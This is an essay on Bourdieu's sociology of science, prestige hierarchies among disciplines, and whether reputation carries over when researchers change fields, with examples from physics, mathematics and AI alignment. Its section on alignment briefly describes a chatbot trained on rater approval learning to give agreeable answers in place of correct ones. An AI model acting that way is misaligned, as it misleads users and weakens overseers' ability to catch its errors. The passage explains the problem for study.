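# Prestige between scientific disciplines and whether it carries over when researchers change fields

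## What are a scientific field and scientific capital?

Scientific disciplines differ in prestige, and so do the researchers within them. Researchers who change disciplines, or who speak in public on a subject outside their own, bring their methods, habits of thought and reputation with them. Much of the vocabulary for distinguishing these comes from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu (1930–2002). He described a science as a *field*, a structured arena in which researchers compete for recognition under shared rules. He called the competence and recognition that let them speak with authority in that field *scientific capital*.

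A researcher's prestige can carry over to subjects outside the field where they earned it. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories accuse the AI company Anthropic of racing to build a technology that it warns is dangerous. One signatory is Sheldon Glashow, who shared the 1979 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on the forces between elementary particles. The organizers list him as a Nobel laureate and an emeritus professor at Harvard, and they mention no work of his on AI. They list the mathematician Peter Scholze by his Fields Medal in the same way. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), in the Center's newsletter, reported that more than 1,000 people had signed, including Nobel, Turing and Fields prizewinners. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026),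 a report for the news site The Next Web, also put the Nobel and Turing winners ahead of the other signatories. Signing a statement about a company's conduct is not making a technical claim, and some signatories, such as the computer scientist Judea Pearl, have long records in AI. Still, the organizers presumably expected a prize for particle physics to add credibility to a statement about AI.

### The field

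Bourdieu had already studied art, religion and high fashion as fields when he turned to science in *La spécificité du champ scientifique et les conditions sociales du progrès* (1975), and he returned to it in *The Peculiar History of Scientific Reason* (1991). In both papers he argued against the picture of a harmonious scientific community in which the best idea wins on merit alone. He objected equally to historians who derived science directly from the economy, as Franz Borkenau had done when he linked mechanistic philosophy to the rise of manufacturing. Bourdieu thought both accounts left out the small social world in which scientists work, which has its own rewards, powers and ways of admitting newcomers.

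He defines that world, the field, as both a distribution and a competition. At any moment each researcher, laboratory and university holds some amount of the capital specific to that science, and the pattern of these holdings is the field's structure. The holders compete to raise the value of what they have, either by preserving the pattern or by changing it. Past contests produced the present distribution, which shapes the next contest because what researchers can reasonably attempt depends on what they already hold. For example, a professor with a large laboratory can take on a ten-year project that a postdoctoral researcher whose contract ends next summer cannot.

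Bourdieu and Wacquant (1992) compared a field to a game in which each player has a pile of tokens of several colors. Each color stands for a kind of capital, such as money, connections or learning. Two players with equally large piles will play differently if one holds mostly money and the other mostly learning. Players can also try to change how much one color is worth relative to another. A token's value depends on the game. Knowledge of Greek or integral calculus, for example, is capital only in a field that uses it. Bourdieu and Wacquant acknowledged that the comparison has limits, since nobody designed the scientific field, its regularities are mostly unwritten, and its participants argue about where it ends. They proposed to place the boundary, case by case, where the field's effects stop being detectable.

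### Scientific capital

In the 1975 paper, Bourdieu defined scientific authority as an inseparable combination of technical ability and social power. Panofsky (2011), in *Field Analysis and Interdisciplinary Science*, defines scientific capital as the combination of expertise, social skill and resources that a scientist needs to win recognition from other scientists. On this view, know-how and reputation belong in one concept because scientists use both in the same contests.

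By 1991 Bourdieu was dividing this capital according to who grants it. *Strictly scientific authority* comes from a researcher's competitors, who grant it for specific successes, above all for an acceptable solution to a problem that the field already considers worth solving. This recognition is hard to get because only rivals are able to judge the work, and they have little reason to accept it without examining it closely. *Social authority in matters of science* comes from an institution, most often a school or university, which delegates it by conferring a degree, a chair or a post. A professor keeps a chair even if competitors think little of their latest paper. Schirone (2023), in *Field, capital, and habitus*, a review of Bourdieu's influence on the quantitative study of science, finds a similar distinction elsewhere in his work, between the prestige that researchers acquire in a field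 and an "academic capital" more closely tied to university bureaucracy.

Over time, recognition from competitors tends to turn into institutional authority. Bourdieu illustrated this in a 1976 version of his paper, available in Spanish as *El campo científico*, with the physicist Fred Reif's account of careers in physics. Good marks get a student into a well-known college. The college and the right letters of recommendation lead to graduate school, and a degree from a known institution under a known researcher leads to a job. From then on, a reputation among colleagues brings grants, good students, invitations, prizes and seats on government committees. Eventually the physicist helps decide whom others hire and fund. Bourdieu worried that such authority can hold back new scientific authority. For example, someone who earned a chair with a discovery thirty years ago may be able to obstruct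 the person who has just shown that the discovery was wrong.

Rank also affects how able a researcher seems. Bourdieu held that the signs that mark out the learned, once robes and ermine and now titles and distinctions, change how people see technical competence itself. People assessing a young researcher generally know which university, or in France which of the selective *grandes écoles*, the candidate attended, and he concluded that this knowledge always contaminates their judgement. He thought this happened without dishonesty, because assessors see a paper and its author's position together and cannot discount the position afterwards.

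Bourdieu wrote that to accumulate scientific capital is to make a name for oneself, and he used this idea to explain the order of authors' names on papers. The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman had found that Nobel laureates do not appear first on joint papers more often than other scientists, although authors are normally listed in order of their contribution. Bourdieu's explanation was that readers notice and remember a name they already know wherever it appears, so a laureate gives up very little by letting a junior colleague go first.

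### Autonomy and the price of entry

How far rank can stand in for ability depends on a field's *autonomy*, the degree to which it judges work by its own standards and not by outside rank, money or power. Bourdieu expected autonomy to vary between disciplines and to change over time within each. It grows as a science accumulates results, instruments and formal methods, especially mathematical ones, that a person must master before taking part. It shrinks under outside pressure, which is strongest where findings might disturb accepted views of society. The social sciences are therefore in a weak position, as astronomy was in Copernicus's time, when astronomers still had to win from the Church the right to settle astronomical questions among themselves.

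Highly autonomous fields are hard to enter. In the most autonomous sciences, researchers can only address their rivals, and the only power that works is competence those rivals acknowledge. Appeals to anyone else backfire. For example, Bourdieu cited the editor of the American physicists' official journal, who announced that he would reject papers whose contents had already appeared in the daily press. In less autonomous fields, rank distorts judgment more, and people who merely control posts and budgets can exercise something that passes for scientific authority. Researchers there may also bypass their competitors, address the public, and then use the fame they gain in the scientific debate.

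In Bourdieu's theory, autonomy also explains how scientists who compete for standing can still arrive at the truth. In an autonomous field, a researcher can defeat a rival only by scientific means, and every rival is checking. Albert and Kleinman (2011), in *Bringing Pierre Bourdieu to Science and Technology Studies*, contrast this with the view of the American sociologist Robert Merton, who explained scientists' conduct by their obedience to shared norms. For Bourdieu, scientists offer rational arguments because that is the legitimate way to compete in such a field. A reputation won in an autonomous field is therefore decent evidence of competence in that field, but weaker evidence about anything else. An imported reputation should count most in fields with low autonomy, where there are fewer ways to test the newcomer.

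### Illusio and the definition of good science

Researchers who compete bitterly over a result still agree that it is worth fighting over. Bourdieu called this shared belief *illusio*, from the Latin *ludus*, a game. It includes a willingness to spend years on questions that don't interest outsiders, and a practical sense of the game, which lets an experienced researcher tell an important problem from a pointless one before being able to say why. Bourdieu thought the two were inseparable. He described entering a field as a kind of inner transformation, in which newcomers set aside ordinary ways of thinking and tacitly accept the stakes. Researchers who arrive from another discipline have already gone through this for a different game, and they may be highly skilled but still have poor judgment about which of the new field's problems matter.

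Members of a field agree that its work is worth doing, but they can still disagree about which work is best. If a field values large experiments, people who run them have a lot of capital, and that capital loses value if the field comes to value theory instead. Leading researchers therefore have a stake in how good science is defined. According to Bourdieu, they try to impose a definition in which the most accomplished science consists in "having, being, and doing what they themselves have, are, and do." His example was the heads of large research organizations, who must present their own way of working as the correct one. It involves big random samples, statistical analysis, and formal results, and so requires a big staff and a big budget. He interpreted many priority disputes similarly. When one party noticed an anomaly and the other built the theory that made it a fact, their dispute over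 who made the discovery is also about whether observation or theory ranks higher. Nobody neutral can settle the matter, because everyone competent to judge has capital at stake.

*Structural Power and Epistemologies in the Scientific Field*, a study of biology in Switzerland, examines the divide between functional and evolutionary biologists using the idea that disputes over method are also disputes over power. The same idea applies to people who change fields. A mathematician who enters a new subject benefits if researchers there come to value proofs. They may be right to value them, but the mathematician's benefit is a reason to ask what the proofs have explained.

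### Sincere conversions

Bourdieu described a researcher's choice of topic as an investment. Scientists crowd into the problems that offer the most prestige, which lowers the average return, so some turn to less prestigious subjects with less competition. But he denied that they act like speculators. He observed that people change their scientific outlook before all the reasons that could justify the change are available, so they cannot be working from a full calculation. They follow a sense of where the field is going, which they acquired through long experience in it. He wrote that the best-adapted shifts of investment "can be lived out as conversions," in the religious sense, meaning that researchers experience a change that suits their prospects as a change of conviction.

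Suppose a physicist takes up a new subject just as money and attention begin to flow into it. On Bourdieu's account, the physicist may be sincere and still have been influenced by the opportunity, so asking about motives will seldom settle why people move. But if both calculated and sincere moves fit the theory, almost any well-timed move will seem to confirm it. *Bourdieu's Rationalist Science of Science* (2011), a critique in the journal *Cultural Sociology*, makes the related criticism that Bourdieu derived his framework mostly from a priori reasoning about competitors and capital. The remark about conversions is best read as a warning against easy inferences from motive, not as a finding about how often such moves occur.

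### Is science really autonomous?

The main objection to the theory concerns autonomy. Hélène Mialet, a scholar of science studies, raised it in a 2003 review that Panofsky quotes. Bourdieu had warned late in life that science was in danger of losing its independence. Mialet replied that the danger lies in believing science was ever independent, a belief Bourdieu himself helped to keep alive. Newer sociologists of science, she wrote, try to show how many attachments the sciences have. Laboratories depend on firms, ministries, patients, instrument makers and armies, and a theory that starts from a self-contained world of competing scientists may obscure these ties.

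Panofsky answers that autonomy, which Bourdieu saw as a virtue, is also a variable that researchers can assess case by case. His own case is behavior genetics, the study of genetic influences on behavior, whose members come from psychology, psychiatry, genetics and other disciplines. The field is autonomous to the extent that its members have a standard of good science that differs from those of psychology and genetics. Panofsky conducted thirty-six interviews with behavior geneticists, critics and commentators, and also looked at whose recognition the scientists sought. Most behavior geneticists treated the field as a place to earn credit that they could use in their home disciplines. A minority, mostly researchers who work with animals, valued it for its own sake and wished that their colleagues would take one another more seriously. By that measure, behavior genetics has modest autonomy.

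The reply defends the method well. One can use the concept without believing that any science is sealed off, and Panofsky uses it to trace the kind of attachment Mialet had in mind, at least between sciences. The reply is less effective in defending Bourdieu's own estimates of how autonomous particular institutions were. Schirone reports the sociologist Michael Burawoy's charge that Bourdieu thought universities more independent of market pressure than they were. He also cites Gil Eyal's argument that field theory works better for relations within a field than for relations between fields, which is a problem for anyone who wants to follow researchers from one field to another. Bourdieu wrote little about what happens when holders of different scientific capitals meet. Panofsky extended the theory to the "exchange rates" between these capitals, meaning how much capital from one field is worth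 in another.

### AI alignment and outsized influence

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than people. This is difficult partly because developers usually train a system on a measurable substitute for what they want. If they reward a chatbot for answers that human raters like, it may learn to give agreeable answers instead of correct ones, and the raters will catch fewer of its errors as its abilities overtake theirs. People work on such problems in AI companies, universities and nonprofit institutes, and many of them trained in other fields, such as mathematics, physics or philosophy. Alignment is young and has few settled methods for a newcomer to master. Some of its central questions concern systems more capable than any that now exist, so experiments can answer them only in part. On Bourdieu's account,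 outside reputations should count for a good deal under these conditions, but evidence is needed to show whether they do.

Influence in such a field may take the form of citations, posts, money or a hearing from governments. *Outsized influence* is more influence than an equally skilled newcomer without the reputation would have gained with the same work. In symbols, let I(w, s, r) be the influence of a person with work w, skill s and a reputation r from another field. The outsized part is then

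I(w, s, r) − I(w, s, 0).

A newcomer can have a lot of influence without any of it being outsized, if the work would have spread just as far under an unknown name. Nobody can observe I(w, s, 0) directly for a famous person, so researchers must estimate it from comparisons. Glashow's signature is an unusually clear case because it came with no new research on AI. Any influence his prize added to the statement was outsized in this sense, though it may have been small.

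When a newcomer to a field produces influential work, there are three rival explanations. The first is *transferred skill*, in which the newcomer did better work by bringing something the field lacked, such as a mathematical technique. The second is *transferred reputation*, in which reviewers, funders and journalists gave the work more attention because of the name on it. Only this explanation implies that the work had more influence than its quality warranted. The third is *selection*. Demanding disciplines admit and keep unusually able people, and those who then succeed in a second discipline may be abler still, so they would have done well from any starting point.

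If reviewers judge the same paper with and without its author's name, an advantage from reputation should disappear when the name is removed, while an advantage from skill or selection should remain. Distinguishing skill from selection requires comparing the newcomer with equally able people who never learned the technique.

The difference in standing between researchers who publish the same amount but hold degrees of different prestige is not a reliable measure of the effect of reputation. Bourdieu objected to using this comparison in 1976. A prestigious degree influences how others judge its holder, but it also affects how much and what the holder publishes, through contact with well-known teachers and encouragement to attempt more ambitious problems. Holding output constant therefore removes part of the effect of prestige. Selection can bias the estimate in the other direction, because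 people with prestigious degrees tend to have been abler to begin with, and publication counts do not capture all of that ability.

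## Is there a prestige ranking of the sciences?

To tell whether researchers carry prestige from one field to another, we need to know which fields have more of it. Most academics could probably give a ranking. In an extract from his career guide *Tomorrow's Professor*, Reis (2016) says that the hard sciences tend to have more prestige than the social sciences or the humanities. The usual ranking descends from mathematics and physics through chemistry and biology to psychology and sociology. It combines prestige in the ordinary sense, which is how much other scholars and the public esteem a field, with three other things: how general the field's subject is, how much its researchers agree, and how hard the field is to enter.

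### Comte's hierarchy

The French philosopher Auguste Comte (1798–1857) arranged the sciences in order of decreasing generality and increasing complexity: mathematics, astronomy, physics, chemistry, biology, and the study of society, which he later named sociology. He thought that the more complex sciences developed later and were less precise. A sociologist studies people, who are also organisms and physical objects, so more factors can vary at once and are harder to isolate.

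Fanelli (2010) points out in *“Positive” Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences* that Comte considered sociology the least developed science, but also the queen of the disciplines and the goal of all research. Comte did not intend his order of the sciences as a ranking of merit, and someone could accept all of it and still hold sociologists in the highest regard.

### Agreement among researchers

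Later scholars used Comte's order to predict how much researchers in a field would agree. In fields with simple subjects, usually called "hard", evidence should settle arguments quickly, and researchers should come to share theories, methods and a sense of which findings matter. In "soft" fields, a scientist's reputation, politics or taste should have more influence on the outcome. If so, reputations earned in other fields should also matter more in soft fields, as in Bourdieu's less autonomous ones.

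In *The Hierarchy of the Sciences?* (1983), the sociologist Stephen Cole compared the natural and social sciences and found few of the expected differences. For example, if physicists shared clearer standards than sociologists, they should have agreed more when rating grant proposals to the US National Science Foundation, but the level of agreement was similar. Cole did find, according to the encyclopedia article *Hard and soft science*, that the material in hard-science textbooks stayed more consistent over time, while soft-science textbooks relied on more recent work. He concluded that physics has a larger core of settled knowledge, but that researchers at the frontier disagree about equally in every science.

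Fanelli examined the frontier differently, by searching 10,837 journals for papers that used the phrase "test the hypothesis" or a close variant and recording whether each of 2,434 papers had supported its hypothesis. He reasoned that researchers tend to find what they expect and that strict methods should limit this, so soft fields should report more positive results. Overall, 84% of the papers reported full or partial support. The share was lowest in space science, at 70.2%, and highest in psychology and psychiatry, at 91.5%. The odds of a positive result were about 2.3 times as high in the social sciences as in the physical sciences, with biology in between, after he adjusted for papers with several hypotheses and for the difference between pure and applied disciplines.

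The order was rough. In the unadjusted figures, physics and chemistry had more positive results than the general social sciences. Applied disciplines showed no significant trend, and the statistical models never reduced the error in predicting a paper's result by more than 5.1%. Fanelli also classified the papers himself, knowing which discipline each came from. A high success rate may also have an innocent explanation, such as social scientists testing hypotheses that they already have good reason to believe. *A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades* (2015) found no consistent pattern across the physical, biological and social sciences in how the ratio of positive to negative results had changed over time. This is a weak test of Fanelli's claim, which is about how common positive results are in each discipline rather than how that has changed.

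Fanelli and Glänzel (2013), in *Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences*, used a larger sample of 28,893 papers in 12 disciplines, from the start of 2012. They measured features that earlier researchers had linked to agreement. Papers can be short when readers already share the background, and they can cite recent work when the field settles its questions quickly. Papers written at the same time will each have several references in common with a small number of others when researchers concentrate on a few well-defined problems. On most of these measures, the biological sciences fell between the physical and social sciences, with molecular biology and biochemistry closer to the physical end than ecology and zoology. This counts against a simple split between natural and social science, which would have produced a jump, and against the view that the disciplines have no order.

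These are still indirect signs of agreement. Large teams may reflect large budgets, and older references may reflect custom. Fanelli and Glänzel replied that if research habits were only custom, most disciplines would by now look like astrophysics, because researchers in so many of them envy physics for its accuracy and prestige. Their reply assumes that physics is prestigious. They did not measure prestige directly, and neither did Fanelli in 2010 or Cole.

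More recent data on agreement fit Comte's order even less well. Van Buskirk, Hohmann and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences*, asked 3,510 faculty members in 13 fields at US universities where they would like to publish, and then had them choose between pairs of journals or other outlets. The researchers predicted each person's choices from those of everyone else in the same field. The predictions were right 79.2% of the time in economics, the highest figure, and 66.5% in computer science, the lowest, compared with 50% for random guessing. The overlap between individuals' top five outlets and their field's top five was 71.3% in economics and 16.4% in computer science. Economics, a social science, therefore showed strong agreement, as did chemistry and physics.

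Computer science therefore ranks as soft on this measure, although in Fanelli's 2010 study its rate of positive results was closer than that of physics to the rate in space science. The measure reflects agreement about where to publish, not about what is true. Computer science ranges from proofs about algorithms to studies of how people use their phones, so its researchers may just need different outlets. A figure for the whole discipline is also weak evidence about machine learning, the branch that builds systems that learn from data.

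### Prestige within mathematics

Fields can differ in prestige even when researchers in all of them largely agree on which results are true. Mathematicians expect a published result to come with a full proof, so they seldom dispute whether it is true. Yet Schlenker (2020), in *The prestige and status of research fields within mathematics*, found a clear ranking of subfields. He analyzed 247,677 articles published in about 140 leading journals between 1984 and 2016, assuming that the best departments, most selective journals and top prizes would favor any subfields that mathematicians value more.

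Algebraic geometry, in which he included number theory, accounted for about 17% of the output of Ivy League universities but only about 8% in departments he ranked between 101st and 300th. (He gave more weight to longer papers and more highly cited journals.) It was also prominent in the three most selective journals and among Fields Medal winners. Nobody had won the medal for statistics or numerical methods.

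Schlenker attributes this ranking to *focus*, or how much people in a subfield care about the same few hard problems. The word "conjecture" appears in the review-database entries of more than 15% of papers in algebraic geometry, and hardly ever in those for statistics. He acknowledges that this evidence is limited, but it fits Bourdieu's view that scientists win recognition above all by solving problems their competitors already consider important. Neither usefulness nor citations explain the ranking. Funders tend to prefer applied subfields, while top departments prefer abstract ones. In June 2020, the tenth most cited scholar listed under statistics on Google Scholar had 166,049 citations, while the tenth under algebraic geometry had 10,156.

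The ranking also changed within a few decades. Probability was almost absent from Ivy League departments in the 1980s but had become important by the 2010s, while analysis nearly disappeared. Schlenker distinguishes such changes in prestige from fashion, in which a field attracts people and money because rapid progress seems likely. His example is deep learning, which is machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks.

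### Difficulty of entry

A field can be hard to enter because it takes years to learn, has few jobs, or admits only strong applicants. Schlenker notes that high-status subfields such as algebraic geometry and topology are hard to move into because they require a lot of background. He also concluded from a quick search of job advertisements that they offer fewer jobs than statistics or numerical analysis. If that is right, a young mathematician who wants a secure career may do better in a lower-status subfield.

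Economists have argued that their field ranks above others because it attracts stronger applicants. *The Superiority of Economists* (Fourcade, Ollion and Algan, 2015) quotes the economist Richard Freeman, who wrote that sociologists and political scientists "know less than we do, or so we believe," and that economics attracts stronger students, judging by their scores on the standard US test for admission to graduate school. These scores are evidence that economists are selected for ability. They may also raise the field's prestige if outsiders assume that anyone admitted must be clever, but they don't show whether outsiders assume this.

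### Surveys of esteem

Surveys that ask researchers directly about other disciplines tend to be narrow. In a survey by Michigan State University researchers, about 500 earth scientists considered social scientists less competent than natural scientists, according to Times Higher Education's *Social scientists ‘seen as less competent’ by science academics* (2019). Fourcade and colleagues cite a survey from the early 2000s in which 77% of graduate students in elite economics programs agreed that economics is the most scientific of the social sciences. But that is economists' opinion of their own field, so it isn't evidence of how others regard them.

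Some evidence suggests a ranking within computing that resembles the one in mathematics. In *Where the Women Are*, Kleinberg and Marsh (2025) asked US faculty about hypothetical researchers who did either theoretical or applied work. Respondents expected the applied researchers to have less success with publication, tenure, awards and funding. These expectations are about careers, but they presumably reflect what respondents think their colleagues value.

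Surveys of the public cover many more fields. In *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists*, Gligorić, van Kleef and Rutjens (2024) asked 2,780 Americans to each rate four out of 45 occupations for competence and trust. Participants then imagined a complex national problem and divided 100 points of influence over the decision among seven parties, including politicians, citizens, themselves and one kind of scientist. The table gives the average scores for some of the occupations.

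| Occupation | Competence (1–7) | Trust (1–7) | Influence (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicist | 6.34 | 5.33 | 28.6 |
| Mathematician | 6.33 | 5.27 | 26.4 |
| Computer scientist | 6.26 | 5.05 | 24.9 |
| Data scientist | 6.13 | 5.02 | 32.0 |
| Economist | 5.70 | 4.28 | 24.1 |
| Sociologist | 5.54 | 4.67 | 25.1 |
| Political scientist | 5.26 | 3.71 | 18.4 |

The competence scores resemble the usual ranking of the sciences, but the influence scores do not. Participants rated sociologists about as influential as computer scientists, and data scientists as more influential than physicists. Computer scientists ranked tenth of the 45 occupations for competence but thirty-third for trust, and economists ranked second to last for trust.

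The competence ratings may partly reflect a stereotype. *Social evaluations of scientific occupations* (Gligorić, van Kleef and Rutjens, 2022) describes a British survey in which people gave higher competence ratings to occupations that seemed more typical of science, with a correlation of 0.88. Physical, mathematical and biomedical occupations scored highest, while computing occupations were about average.

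The answers also depend on who is asked. Khan (2008), in *Is medicine more "scientific" than physics?*, discusses a 2006 survey in which Americans rated how scientific various fields were, with 4 as the top score. Medicine came first at 3.81, ahead of biology and physics at 3.68 each. But the score for physics rose from 3.36 among people who had not finished high school to 3.92 among those with graduate degrees, who ranked it first. Medicine's score hardly changed with education.

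Gligorić and colleagues did not list machine learning or AI as an occupation in either survey. The closest figures come from *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025), for which a national panel of US adults answered the same questions about AI scientists and scientists in general. In February 2025, AI scientists scored 3.65 out of 5 for competence and 2.97 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.91 and 3.56 for scientists in general. They scored especially badly on a question about unintended consequences, so part of the gap probably reflects worry about what they are building rather than doubts about their ability. Public opinion may also differ from that of other researchers, among whom AI's standing has been rising.

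### The circularity problem

The *status-gradient thesis* (a descriptive label, not a standard term) is the claim that researchers tend to move from higher-prestige to lower-prestige fields and gain authority in the new field because of where they came from. Testing it requires a ranking of fields from an independent source, such as a good survey, because a ranking inferred from the moves themselves would fit the thesis whichever way most people moved. Suppose that over a decade 30 physicists move into biology and 5 biologists move into physics. An observer who assumes that people move to less prestigious fields would conclude that physics has more prestige. If the numbers were reversed, the same observer would conclude that biology has more.

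With many fields, the problem is less obvious but does not go away. Let N be the number of moves between fields, and let D(R) be the number that go downward under some ranking R, with no ties. If one turns the ranking upside down, every upward move becomes a downward one, so

D(R) + D(R reversed) = N.

So half or more of the moves must go downward in at least one of the two rankings. Someone who picks the ranking that best fits the moves will never find that most go upward, even if everyone chose a destination at random.

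Schlenker's study has a milder form of this problem. He found that mathematicians at leading departments tended to leave subfields of falling status and enter those of rising status. But he measured a subfield's status partly by how many mathematicians at leading departments worked in it and whom those departments recruited. If mathematicians at Princeton take up probability, the move itself raises that subfield's measured status. His figures for prizes and selective journals are more independent of such moves, though mathematicians who move also publish papers and win prizes.

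The claim that prestige produces authority can become circular too. If the only evidence that physics outranks biology is that biologists defer to physicists, that deference can't also be evidence for the claim.

An independent measure of prestige would record what people think of different fields before the researchers under study move. Researchers in many disciplines could compare pairs of fields other than their own, much as Van Buskirk and colleagues had people compare journals. The questions would need to distinguish esteem from difficulty, usefulness and trust, and to treat machine learning separately from the rest of computer science. The survey would have to be repeated, because a subfield's standing can change within a few decades. It would also have to include the people whose opinion matters to the newcomer, such as grant reviewers in biology for a physicist who wants a biology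 grant, or officials and voters for one who wants to change government policy.

Such a ranking makes the status-gradient thesis testable. The thesis would fail if researchers moved up as often as down, after adjusting for field size, or if those who moved down gained no more authority than equally skilled people who moved up.

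## Do scientists move from high-prestige to low-prestige fields?

The status-gradient thesis goes back to *Social factors in the origins of a new science*, by the sociologists Joseph Ben-David and Randall Collins (1966), which explains why psychology first became an experimental science in Germany. Their main example was Wilhelm Wundt, who trained in medicine and worked for years in physiology before taking chairs in philosophy, first at Zurich and then at Leipzig, where he founded his psychological laboratory in 1879. On their account, physiology had the higher scientific standing, but nearly all its chairs were occupied, while philosophy had more openings. A physiologist who became a philosopher therefore improved his career prospects but lost standing. He could recover some of it by applying physiological methods to philosophers' questions about the mind, which kept him attached to the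 more respected group and might raise his new field to the level of physiology. By the same reasoning, someone who moves to a field of higher standing does better to adopt that field's methods. Ben-David and Collins called Wundt's move *role-hybridization*, meaning that he fitted the methods of his old role to the subject matter of his new one and so created a third role, that of the experimental psychologist.

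This argument is narrower than the status-gradient thesis. In it, the shortage of chairs explains why Wundt moved, and the difference in standing explains only what he did afterwards. If philosophy had ranked above physiology, the shortage would still have made him leave. Ben-David and Collins relied on the history of one discipline, and the historian Dorothy Ross criticized their version of it in the same journal a year later. Wundt wrote long works on logic and ethics, and he thought laboratory experiments were unsuited to studying language and other higher mental processes. He seems to have adopted more of the philosopher's role than the argument suggests.

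Some later evidence suggests that movers keep their old habits. *Migration Patterns of U.S. Ph.D.s Among Disciplines and Specialties* (Hargens, 1986) cites work by Van Houten and colleagues on Dutch physicists who had moved into other disciplines. These physicists tended to pursue their own research programs and to prefer basic questions to applied ones. They were also more likely to be doing research than colleagues who had not changed fields. But they were not compared with people who had moved into physics, so they may have kept their methods because they knew them best.

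In *The Scientific Community* (1965), Warren Hagstrom had already described competition as a reason to change fields. Scientists who want credit for a discovery sometimes move to fields where they have fewer rivals. As Hargens explains, Hagstrom also argued that one field has more prestige than another because it supplies more information to the other field than it receives. Particle physics, for example, is often considered more fundamental than other branches of physics because those branches borrow more from it than it borrows from them.

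If Hagstrom is right, scientists may move down the ranking without thinking about prestige. A particle physicist's methods are useful in the fields that borrow from particle physics, while researchers in those fields have less to offer in return. This is the transferred-skill explanation applied to the decision to move. Michael Mulkay discussed the connection between the movement of people and the movement of ideas in *Conceptual Displacement and Migration in Science* (1974), and Hargens also expected scholars to move in the same direction as ideas. The transferred-skill explanation and the status-gradient thesis both predict downward moves, so we can't tell which is correct by counting them.

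### Marginal movers and secure movers

Sociologists also disagree about which researchers change fields. If they tend to be prizewinners rather than unknown postdocs, more of their influence in the new field could come from the reputation they already had.

Dietmar Braun reviewed this disagreement in *Why do Scientists Migrate?* (Braun, 2012), a paper about moves from established fields into new ones. He reads Bourdieu as saying that the movers are mostly researchers with little scientific capital. They would rise slowly in a field that others dominate, so they have a reason to look for one with fewer competitors, or to challenge the ideas on which the leaders' standing rests. Daryl Chubin similarly emphasized "marginal scientists", whose weak ties to the rest of their community make them less bound by its conservatism.

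Scott Frickel and Neil Gross argued in 2005 that established researchers move first. People at the top of a field can work at its edges because they no longer risk punishment for doing so, and colleagues even expect them to "present weird ideas". A failed venture that may end a postdoc's career takes up only some of a tenured professor's time. Frickel and Gross thought dissatisfaction was important too, since scientists also leave when their field fails to answer the questions they care about. But their theory covers only movements that protest against established ideas, and Braun points out that many new specialties develop without such protest.

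Earlier work on "invisible colleges", the informal networks through which leading scientists exchange news, also gave the elite the main role. On this view, the leaders enter a new area first and others follow because of their authority. The leaders' reputation then affects where a whole group of researchers goes, even if the leaders moved out of curiosity.

### A model of the decision

Braun combined these motives in a model of a scientist who is deciding whether to enter a new field. The value of working in a field is

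U = wR + (1 − w)RES.

Here R is the reputation the scientist expects to gain there, and RES is the expected resources, mainly employment prospects. The weight w runs from 0 to 1 and represents how much the scientist cares about reputation compared with resources. Braun then multiplies U by the perceived effectiveness of the field's theories and methods, also between 0 and 1, because scientists want to solve problems as well as advance their careers. He calls this number m for the old field and n for the new one. If moving is free and certain to succeed, the scientist moves when

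nU(new) > mU(old).

In an invented example, a physicist expects R = 5 and RES = 3 in the old field and R = 4 and RES = 6 in the new one, and thinks both fields' methods are equally effective. The old field is then worth 5w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 2w, and the new one is worth 4w + 6(1 − w) = 6 − 2w, so the new field is worth more when w is below 0.75. A physicist who gives reputation and resources equal weight will move, while one who cares almost only about reputation will stay.

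Moving also has costs, C. Braun thinks the most important is the time it takes to learn new concepts and methods, which grows with the distance between the fields. Movers may also lose contact with old colleagues and have to find money for new equipment. Finally, p is the probability that the new field will establish itself, which depends on whether older disciplines resist it and whether funders support it. The scientist now moves when

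pnU(new) + (1 − p)mU(old) − C > mU(old),

which simplifies to

nU(new) − mU(old) > C/p.

Suppose that both fields have an effectiveness of 1, the move carries a penalty of 0.4, and the new field has a 50% chance of success. The physicist then moves only if the gain, 3 − 4w, exceeds 0.8, which means w must be below 0.55.

Under the formula, a scientist whose new field fails still receives the full value of the old one, minus the loss from the attempt. This may be true of a tenured professor. But a postdoc who leaves for three years may have nothing to return to, so the term (1 − p)mU(old) should be close to zero. With w at 0.5, the professor in the example moves, because the gain of 1 exceeds 0.8. The postdoc would stay, because moving has an expected value of 2.1 and staying has a certain value of 4. Frickel and Gross's argument about security therefore follows from a small change to the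 model.

The model has no term for the prestige of a researcher's original field, but we could represent an imported reputation by a higher R in the new field. If people there are impressed by physicists, the expected reputation might rise from 4 to 5. Ignoring costs again, the new field would then be worth more to any physicist who gave resources any weight. The authority that newcomers gain could therefore be a reason for moving as well as a consequence of it.

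Braun also uses the model to explain why different people move at different times. Senior scientists usually enter first. They want to make an original discovery, and their jobs are secure even if the new field fails. Younger researchers follow, because they have invested little in their old subject and can still make a name in the new one. Once the field has shown results, it attracts mid-career researchers who are tired of their own work, and later people who mainly want the new jobs and grants. If this is right, Chubin and the theorists of elite movement may have been describing different stages of the same process.

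Braun offers the model as a guide to forming hypotheses and does not estimate any of its quantities. Someone who already knows what a scientist did can choose values of R, RES and w that make the model fit, so it cannot explain a particular move until those values are measured independently.

### Who changes subject

Most researchers change subject gradually. Thomas Gieryn found that scientists more often add a new problem to their existing ones than drop them all for a new field. Aleta and colleagues followed 103,246 physicists over 26 years using the American Physical Society's topic codes. According to the summary in *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (Gautheron, 2023), most had moved to entirely different topics by the end of their careers, though often within the same general area of physics. Particle physicists were especially likely to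 stay in their specialty. Aleta and colleagues did not rank the topics by prestige.

Gautheron examined which physicists changed most. He took 2,094 high-energy physicists, most of them theorists, and compared the words in their abstracts from 2000–2009 with those from 2015–2019. In between, the Large Hadron Collider had started up without finding anything that the existing theory had not predicted, while new instruments had opened opportunities in astrophysics. A computer model sorted the vocabulary into 15 research areas, such as neutrinos, dark matter and string theory. Each physicist then received a change score, calculated as

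c = ½ Σ |y(k) − x(k)|,

where x(k) and y(k) are the shares of the physicist's attention that went to area k in the earlier and later periods. A score of 0 means no change and 1 means a complete change. Half of the physicists scored between 0.21 and 0.40.

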